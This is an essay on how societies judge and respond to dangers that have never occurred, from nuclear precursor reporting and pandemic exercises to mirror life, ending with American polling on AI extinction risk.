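The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its accident precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. Plants must by law report safety failures, and analysts estimate how likely each one was to lead to core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) counts an event as a precursor if that chance was at least about 1 in a million, and as a *significant* precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that burned through cables for the safety systems. The programme's analysts put the chance that the fire would lead to core damage at 40%.

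Adding up these chances gives a rough estimate of the accident rate:

estimated rate = sum of the chances ÷ reactor-years of operation

Two near misses that had a 40% and a 30% chance of becoming accidents therefore count together as 0.7 of an accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004) reports that this method gave 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, 46 times the figure in the 1975 study. The estimate may be too high, since counting Three Mile Island as a whole accident ignores the chance that the valve would have closed. But it suggests that plants in the 1970s were more dangerous than Rasmussen's team thought.

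The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 1.6 per 10,000. The programme has identified 40 significant precursors from the 1970s, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since, which inspectors found at Davis-Besse in 2002. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) found 74 precursors of all severities in the past ten years, the lowest ten-year total so far. However, failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common, accounting for 16 precursors in three years.

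American plants have clearly become safer, but only partly because of the programme. The NRC also ordered many changes to equipment and training after Three Mile Island. Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the programme's reports, because its rules and models changed so much. The strongest evidence for precursor reporting is that it can find problems the models leave out, as it did with that missing 30%. Whether finding them prevents accidents depends on how regulators respond.

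### Rehearsing the disaster

An exercise can test whether the response to a disaster would work, but it gives no information about how likely the disaster is, because it assumes that the disaster has happened.

In July 2004, more than 250 officials met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam, which sent water over the levees of New Orleans. The planners expected more than 60,000 deaths and about a million people to lose their homes. Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. It displaced about as many people as they had expected but killed fewer than 2,000. One reason is that at least 80% of residents left beforehand, whereas the planners had assumed only about a third would. The planners also did not plan for the levees to break.

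The forecast was good enough for emergency planning. Officials knew that about 100,000 residents had no car, but they had not finished a plan to move them when Katrina hit. FEMA had put off follow-up meetings in 2005 because it lacked the travel money, reportedly less than $15,000. The exercise still had some value, because rescuers used some of the draft plans.

Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, simulated an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Its report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and warned that social care in particular would be overwhelmed. By June 2020, the government had fully carried out only eight of the report's 22 recommendations. It had moved some of the staff working on them to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Follow-up work did produce a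 draft emergency law, which ministers adapted for Covid-19.

Cygnus did not rehearse lockdowns or mass testing, because the planners had influenza in mind and assumed that it would spread whatever the government did. Alice, a smaller British exercise earlier that year, had considered a coronavirus and recommended work on contact tracing and quarantine, but Britain still entered 2020 with a plan designed mainly for influenza.

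The American exercise Crimson Contagion, held between January and August 2019, involved 12 states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, travellers brought a new influenza from China, and 586,000 Americans died. Participants found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that states would compete for scarce equipment, and that the country could not make enough masks and other protective supplies. The same problems arose in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic, which eventually killed about 1.2 million Americans, roughly twice as many as in the scenario.

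Officials had little time to act on these findings, because the draft report was ready only three months before the first American case. That was too little time to build a mask factory, but the report could have prompted faster orders for supplies in January. Shortages of protective equipment were also a known problem before 2019.

### Forecasting what has never happened

Forecasters can consider any danger, even one with no components to test and no past near misses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought experts on particular risks together with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

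The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. A government that values lives equally would spend several times as much on prevention if it believed the experts rather than the superforecasters.

By the time of a later check, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

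| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favours the experts by only two to four to one. Together, the four rows would favour them by about 65 to 1 if they were independent tests, but all four depend on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one test. The experts were also surprised, but less so.

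Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

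Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will get a perfect score every year until the first catastrophe, so accuracy on such questions is little help in judging a warning system.

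The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Waiting to see whether humanity goes extinct won't settle the dispute. If each group's estimate of the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, someone who trusted both groups equally should be only 50.1% confident in the superforecasters if humanity survives until 2030.

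### Missed dangers and ignored warnings

Several of the best-known failures combine the two problems.

| Case | What the method revealed | What it missed | What people did before the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Danger from small leaks and operator error | The exact sequence at Three Mile Island | The NRC made no systematic use of it |
| Davis-Besse near miss | The stuck valve and the operators' mistake | Little | Nobody told other plants |
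| Tsunami calculation for Fukushima | A wave far above the plant's defences | Little | Managers asked for more research |
| Hurricane Pam | Flooding and mass displacement | Broken levees and the size of the evacuation | Officials left plans unfinished |
| Exercise Cygnus | Too little capacity, especially in social care | Lockdowns and mass testing | Ministers carried out a minority of the recommendations |
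| Crimson Contagion | Shortages and confusion over authority | A longer and deadlier pandemic | Officials had three months and did little |

Inaction looks like the bigger problem in the table, but the table exaggerates it because investigators search the files after a disaster and usually find that someone predicted it. Nobody searches as hard for warnings that came to nothing. The precursor programme later estimated that the Davis-Besse valve failure had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the lowest score that counts as significant. It rated seven other events in 1977 as significant, some with much higher scores. An official with that list in 1978 could reasonably have started with another plant.

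Ignoring a warning is harder to excuse when the response is cheap. Babcock & Wilcox could have sent every plant a page of instructions about stuck valves, and FEMA could have found the travel money. Deciding whether to rebuild a seawall is harder, because most warnings of that kind will never come true in the plant's lifetime. Regulators could require a written answer to each serious warning by a deadline, so that someone would at least have to defend a decision to ignore it.

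### When even small versions have never occurred

Precursor reporting stops working first. If a danger produces no near misses, or nobody can recognize them, there is nothing to report.

Risk assessment can still work if the parts of the accident are familiar. For an engineered pandemic, analysts can use laboratories' records of infected workers, torn gloves and failed air filters to estimate how often a virus might escape. They have much less evidence about how far a new virus would spread, and no failure rate to use for a deliberate release. An attacker will also look for weaknesses the analysts left out.

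This limits how encouraging the 1975 study is. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a forum post about it, concludes that the episode has little relevance to whether people can know what to do about AI. That seems right about the probabilities, because Rasmussen's team understood how reactors worked and had data on pumps and valves, even though they had never seen a commercial meltdown.

Forecasting is always possible, but forecasts are hardest to check in the cases where the other methods fail. A median forecast is probably better than one official's guess, and wide disagreement among forecasters is also useful information. If some put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and others at 6%, regulators can look for policies that make sense at both.

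Exercises depend least on past events, because many of their findings concern institutions that already exist. Participants in Crimson Contagion discovered without a real outbreak that agencies disagreed about who was in charge. An exercise on an unprecedented danger could reveal the same kind of confusion, and officials could fix it and test the new arrangement a month later. For a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond, they would have to rehearse the decisions that come before it, such as ordering a laboratory to stop an experiment, to check who can give the order and how long it takes to arrive.

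## Cases in which governments faced a danger that had never occurred

In six well-known cases, scientists warned of a global danger that had never occurred: an atomic bomb that might ignite the atmosphere, genetically altered microbes, damage to the ozone layer, asteroids, nuclear winter, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. The first two dangers turned out to be absent or very small. The damage to the ozone layer was worse than models had predicted, and the risk from large asteroids looks smaller now that astronomers have found most of them. Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, and nobody has yet made a mirror-image bacterium.

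### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the burning could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

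The physicists had to rely on calculation alone. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if it gains energy from the reactions faster than it loses energy as radiation. Where the physicists lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for example that colliding nitrogen nuclei react as readily as their size allows. Even under these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at extremely high temperatures, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

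The project tested its first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation a year later and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they added that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work.

We now know that the Trinity test could not have set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom still calls it the first man-made existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. If he is right, most of the risk in 1945 lay in the chance that the physicists had overlooked something. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did overlook a reaction in its lithium.

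Compton reportedly said afterwards that the project would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942, maintained that there had never been any chance of it. A few scientists decided the question in secret, and there is no good evidence that they consulted civilian leaders.

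In 1979, two American physicists calculated what it would take for a nuclear bomb to start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the oceans. The water would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and the bomb would have to be about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use constantly and that lives in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain they were safe. In 1973 other researchers gave *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance,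 and the gene worked.

In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium until scientists could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists present. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976.

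The NIH required stronger precautions for riskier experiments. Some were physical, such as airlocks and showers. Others were biological. For certain experiments, scientists had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of culture can contain about a billion bacteria, so the expected number of survivors from a spill of that size is

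1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10

Ten bacteria could still multiply, which is why the NIH wanted physical barriers as well.

Legislators proposed several laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but none passed. The NIH could still enforce its rules on most of the research, because it funded that research and could withdraw the money. It could not enforce them this way on private companies. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, was founded in 1976.

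The rules allowed scientists to learn by trial and error on a small scale, starting with the safer experiments. Scientists could also test directly whether the main fear was justified. In 1979, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Within a few years most biologists agreed that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules rapidly in the early 1980s.

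The US National Institutes of Health could have relaxed its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA research sooner. The rules had no clear procedure for revision, so any proposal to relax them looked like an attempt to break them. One estimate is that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. That is a modest delay to accept for protection against an epidemic, even though the protection turned out to be unnecessary. A regulator who copies the Asilomar approach should decide in advance what evidence would justify loosening the rules.

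### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed ideal for spray cans and refrigerators because they are not poisonous and hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was the problem. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light:

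Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and manufacturers called the theory that CFCs destroy it speculative. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most spray cans. This is an exception to the claim that the public responds only to disasters it remembers, although giving up the sprays was easy because people could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Most European countries did much less, and world production was growing again by the early 1980s because industry was using more CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents.

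Meanwhile the danger seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 an American scientific panel expected continued CFC use to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 the estimate was only 2 to 4%. Then, in May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds.

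In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators officially left the hole out of their discussions, but it very likely influenced them. After aircraft measurements confirmed that CFCs were the cause, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out altogether.

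The American spray-can ban clearly counts as action before harm, since it rested on theory alone. The Montreal Protocol came after scientists had observed the ozone layer thinning, but before anyone could show that the loss had caused extra skin cancers. The full phase-out came after scientists had identified the cause. So governments mostly learned from experience, which was possible because the damage was slow and partly reversible. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

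The world was somewhat lucky that industry had built its products on chlorine rather than bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in 1995 that if industry had used bromine, the world might have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew what to look for.

### Asteroids

Large asteroids have hit Earth before, though rarely, but no human society has recorded a global catastrophe from an impact. In 1980, scientists found evidence that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1992, NASA proposed a systematic search for dangerous asteroids but got little money for it.

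In July 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. The same week, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find the asteroids that could threaten us. The impacts harmed no one and happened hundreds of millions of kilometres away, but they still worked as a focusing event, partly because astronomers had a proposal ready.

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and did so slightly late. In 2005 Congress added a harder target, to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. An asteroid of that size would devastate a region rather than the whole world if it hit, and is much harder to see. By 2025 NASA had found fewer than half of them.

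Detecting an asteroid is useful only if someone can act on the warning. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened its orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, well over the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The mission cost about $325 million and let engineers practise deflection on an asteroid that was no threat to the Earth, so a mistake would do no harm.

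The warning system got a real test in 2025. In late December 2024, astronomers had discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. On 18 February, NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, further observations had cut the chance to almost nothing.

It is normal for the probability to rise before it collapses. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a band 400,000 kilometres wide, and that the Earth, which is about 12,750 kilometres wide, lies somewhere in that band. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is

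12,750 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 3.2%

If better measurements halve the width of the band and the Earth is still inside it, the chance of an impact doubles to 6.4%. The next measurement may put the Earth outside the band, and the chance then falls to zero. A newspaper reader could mistake this for a scare that experts had to retract, although the astronomers had done nothing wrong.

Astronomers have now found more than 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids near the Earth, and none of them is on course to hit us in the next hundred years. The remaining risk from asteroids of that size in this period is therefore less than a tenth of what it seemed before the search. Astronomers can count the large asteroids and calculate where each will go, so they don't have to rely on the odds implied by past impacts. Very few other dangers can be assessed this way.

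### Nuclear winter

Governments had worried for decades about the blast and radiation of a nuclear war. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues described another danger, which they called *nuclear winter*. Burning cities would send so much soot into the upper atmosphere that it could block sunlight for months and ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit.

Scientists who warned of nuclear winter drew their evidence from volcanic eruptions, dust storms on Mars and a simple computer model without oceans, in which temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Models that included oceans and winds soon showed much milder cooling. In 1991 some of the same scientists warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across parts of Asia. The smoke stayed low and soon washed out of the air. Critics treated this as a refutation of nuclear winter,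 although oil fires are a poor test of it because a burning city may lift smoke much higher.

Government research on nuclear winter declined when the Cold War ended. A few university groups continued, and in 2007 one calculated that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cool the world by more than 1 °C. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, later found a much smaller effect. The two groups disagree mainly about how much soot would rise above the clouds, where rain cannot remove it.

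Congress asked for a new assessment in 2021 (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. It found that uncertainties compound along the causal chain from the choice of targets to the effect on society, and that neither the data nor the models are good enough for precise predictions.

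A simple example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the cooling depends on four quantities multiplied together, such as the number of fires and the share of soot that rises high enough, and each could be half or double the best estimate. If all four errors go the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically a factor of about four, which could still be the difference between a poor harvest and a famine.

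The National Academies recommended that government agencies support projects in which several models simulate the same war, so that scientists can see where the results differ. The message at the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, was to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible for military planning, but the extreme cases may matter most when governments decide how much to spend on food reserves.

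The United Nations set up a 21-member panel in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, which might kill billions. According to UNA-UK, 144 countries voted for the panel, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. It first met in September 2025, and its final report is due in 2027. OHS Career describes the panel's study as the first comprehensive UN review of the subject since 1989.

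The effect of the original warning is hard to judge. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that studies of nuclear winter had influenced him, but he also had economic and political reasons to disarm. The theory itself has not been fully tested, because nobody has found a way to do so without burning cities.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. With enough progress, someone might assemble a complete bacterium from such molecules.

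In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Most of the scientists had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make such a bacterium themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread around the world and cause lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans.

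Some of the evidence that mirror bacteria could be dangerous is experimental. Mirror-image proteins resist the process by which immune cells cut up foreign proteins, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could too. But the most worrying claim, that the body would fail to control an infection, is an inference. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, while the evidence on immune defences is less certain. One reason for doubt is that the sugars immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from others already vary in handedness between species.

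Scientists can investigate this doubt by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, without making anything alive. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted by Ireland, thinks they should check this next. Such a test makes waiting useful because it could reveal the danger without creating it.

Adamala and colleagues go further than the scientists at Asilomar did. They recommend that nobody make mirror bacteria, even weakened ones. The weakened *E. coli* of 1976 was a reasonable safeguard against accidents, but someone with a weakened mirror bacterium could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out. Adamala and colleagues also want to block the last steps towards making mirror bacteria, such as building a complete mirror-image genome. They propose no new limits on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs.

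There seems to be little to lose by giving up mirror bacteria. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, and notes that chemists may be able to make the useful molecules without bacteria. Even Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, microbiologists who usually defend risky experiments, concluded in a June 2026 paper that making mirror organisms fails their test for acceptable research. Wain-Hobson, a critic of theirs who quotes the paper in *More tedium to call out* (2026), complains that they have strongly supported experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

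In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells, although scientists had warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the 2024 warning, was one of the four scientists in charge of that project, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

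Since the warning, several American funders have said they will not fund research aimed at mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The strongest government measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in the ban.

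The ban does not cover private funding. Institutions that take federal funds must report such research even when somebody else pays for it, but for those that take none, the rules are only a strong recommendation. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require a new law. The NIH rules had the same weakness in 1976, and synthetic biology now has far more private money behind it.

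Mint says that scientists achieved a moratorium and that it has held. But Fady told Ireland in February 2026 that it was disappointing that no major scientific body had imposed one. Both seem to be describing a voluntary halt by researchers, with no binding rule. The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. They may be right, but they cannot inspect every laboratory.

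Scientists also agree less about restricting research that is further from creating a mirror organism. Some want to ban building a mirror-image ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, because it would bring mirror life much closer. Others want to build one because it would make mirror-image drugs cheaper. RAND researchers argue that governments must act before the first organism exists because it may be too late to contain mirror life afterward, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of their strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They want the United States to seek an agreement with China and other scientific powers from the start, because a pact among allies alone could provoke a race.

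There is still time to act on mirror life, which *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates could be created in 10 to 30 years. At GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Adam Day of the United Nations University argued that slow policy is a bigger problem than poor foresight, citing climate change as an example.

### A disaster that did not come

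If the restraint on mirror life succeeds, people may later conclude that it was unnecessary, as many did about the repairs for the Year 2000 problem. Older software stored years as two digits, so computers might have read "00" as 1900, and people feared failures in banking, electricity and air traffic control. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax.

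They had some evidence, since Italy and Russia had prepared much less than the United States and had few serious failures. But those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Some of the remaining errors were also serious. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and so gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results.

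The best evidence that the Y2K danger was real came from before 2000, when engineers set clocks forward and watched programs fail. Unlike a pandemic exercise, these tests ran on the actual systems. They could show that a particular program needed repair, but not how much of the money was well spent. People still disagree about whether the precautions were worth it, even though the date was fixed, the cause was known and there were countries to compare.

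### What made action easier

The six cases differ in several ways that might explain how people responded.

| Case | Visible sign or analogue | Small group able to decide | Cost of precaution | Substitutes | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | None | Yes | Low for the calculation, very high for giving up the bomb | None | Strong, that it would not happen |
| Recombinant DNA | None | Yes | A delay of a few years | Safer strains and experiments | Enough for a pause |
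| Ozone | None until 1985, then the hole | A few large manufacturers and their governments | Low for spray cans, higher for refrigeration | Yes | Grew with the evidence |
| Asteroids | Craters and the impacts on Jupiter | Yes | Low | Not needed | Strong |
| Nuclear winter | Volcanoes and city fires | Rival governments | Very high, if it means disarming | None that nuclear powers accept | Weak |
| Mirror life | None of the same kind | Yes, so far | Low, so far | Yes, for most uses | Broad, with doubts about immunity |

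A visible sign of danger helped with asteroids and the ozone layer, but it was not necessary. Biologists stopped recombinant DNA research, Americans gave up CFC sprays and funders turned against mirror life without such a sign. The size of the sacrifice looks more important. In every case where people gave something up before the harm appeared, they gave up little or could soon get most of it back. The warning about nuclear winter had the most famous advocates and some of the best analogues, but acting on it would have required the great powers to change how they defend themselves.

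Small groups made most of the early decisions. Scientists and funders could agree to stop an experiment without winning an election, so these cases are only weak evidence about how voters treat unprecedented risks. The spray-can case is the main exception. Small groups can also decide badly, and the physicists of 1945 accepted a risk on behalf of everyone else.

Mint lists five conditions that made restraint on mirror life possible, including a small research community, no commercial investment in the dangerous capability and no country that had staked its position on developing it first. It argues that restraint required all five at once, and contrasts mirror life with artificial intelligence. The older cases are evidence against so strict a requirement. The 1974 moratorium held while Stanford was applying for a patent, and CFCs were already a large industry when governments restricted them.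 Commercial interests probably make restraint harder, but they do not make it impossible.

Compliance with an agreement can also depend on its design. In the discussion that GESDA reported, two speakers said that countries kept to the Montreal Protocol because most of them benefited, and not only because of formal accountability. That is part of the explanation, but the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. A ban on mirror life might need similar incentives if the science becomes profitable.

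Six cases are far too few to establish which condition matters most. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and low cost, available substitutes and expert agreement tend to occur together. The cases are also famous, and a list of famous cases would probably omit warnings that everyone ignored and that came to nothing, as well as technologies that people abandoned out of mistaken fear.

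Nobody can know, either, what would have happened without these precautions. Biologists might have worked safely without the 1974 moratorium, and manufacturers might have replaced CFCs more slowly without the spray-can ban. Mirror life is the hardest case to judge. Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026 anyway, so the absence of one is not yet evidence that the restraint works.

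## Artificial intelligence: public opinion and regulation before any catastrophe

Artificial intelligence is an ongoing test of both claims. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but some of the people who build these systems say a future one could kill everyone. They worry mainly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. AI is a harder case than mirror life because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it and would lose a great deal if governments slowed it down.

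### What Americans believe

In August 2025, Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,446 American adults whether the uncontrollable effects of AI could be "so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind". 58% agreed, 20% disagreed and 20% did not know (Ipsos, 2025). In October 2026, 62% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes people who are not registered to vote.

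Both are close to the 61% who said in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). In the years between, AI improved enormously and its builders' warnings grew louder, but the share of people who believe in the danger hardly changed.

The wording makes it easy to agree, because someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of disaster can truthfully say that AI "may" put humankind at risk. Only 24% agreed strongly in 2025.

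Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026 about how large the risk from AI is. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Voters on both sides of the 2024 presidential election gave similar answers. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly warned of extinction a week before the interviews, which may have raised the numbers.

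The 17% figure is consistent with the low median estimates in the surveys on extinction in general, because a median gives little information about extreme estimates.

### What they vote on

Most Americans also want the government to do more to regulate AI. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adults, 65% said it had done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). In a Fox News poll from May, 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

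AI looks less important when pollsters ask about elections. Pew Research Center (2026) found in October that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of government and the environment. That is a respectable rank for a new issue, but voters could call any number of issues very important.

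The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that made them choose. In it, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as important. Of those who expected extinction, the share who did rank it was therefore about

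(27 − 25) ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

Because of rounding, the true figure could be between about 4% and 11%. Either way, people who expected AI to end humanity were not much more likely than anyone else to treat it as a priority.

The lowest figure comes from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), in which Americans name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In August, September and October 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, a category wider than AI.

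| What the pollster asked | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent? | Balara, May 2026 | 77% |
| Could AI's effects put the future of humankind at risk? | Ipsos, August 2025 | 58% |
| Is AI very important to your vote? | Pew Research Center, October 2026 | 44% |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | The Argument, June 2026 | 6% |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup, October 2026 | 1% |

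Support falls the more a question makes people weigh AI against other things, as it did in the surveys on extinction in general. A politician who reads only the first two rows will expect regulating AI to win far more votes than the last two rows suggest.

Even the 44% who told Pew that AI was very important may not have been thinking of extinction. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 77% were concerned that rivals would use AI to cause political chaos, 71% that it would put too many people permanently out of work, and 61% were concerned about the electricity it uses.

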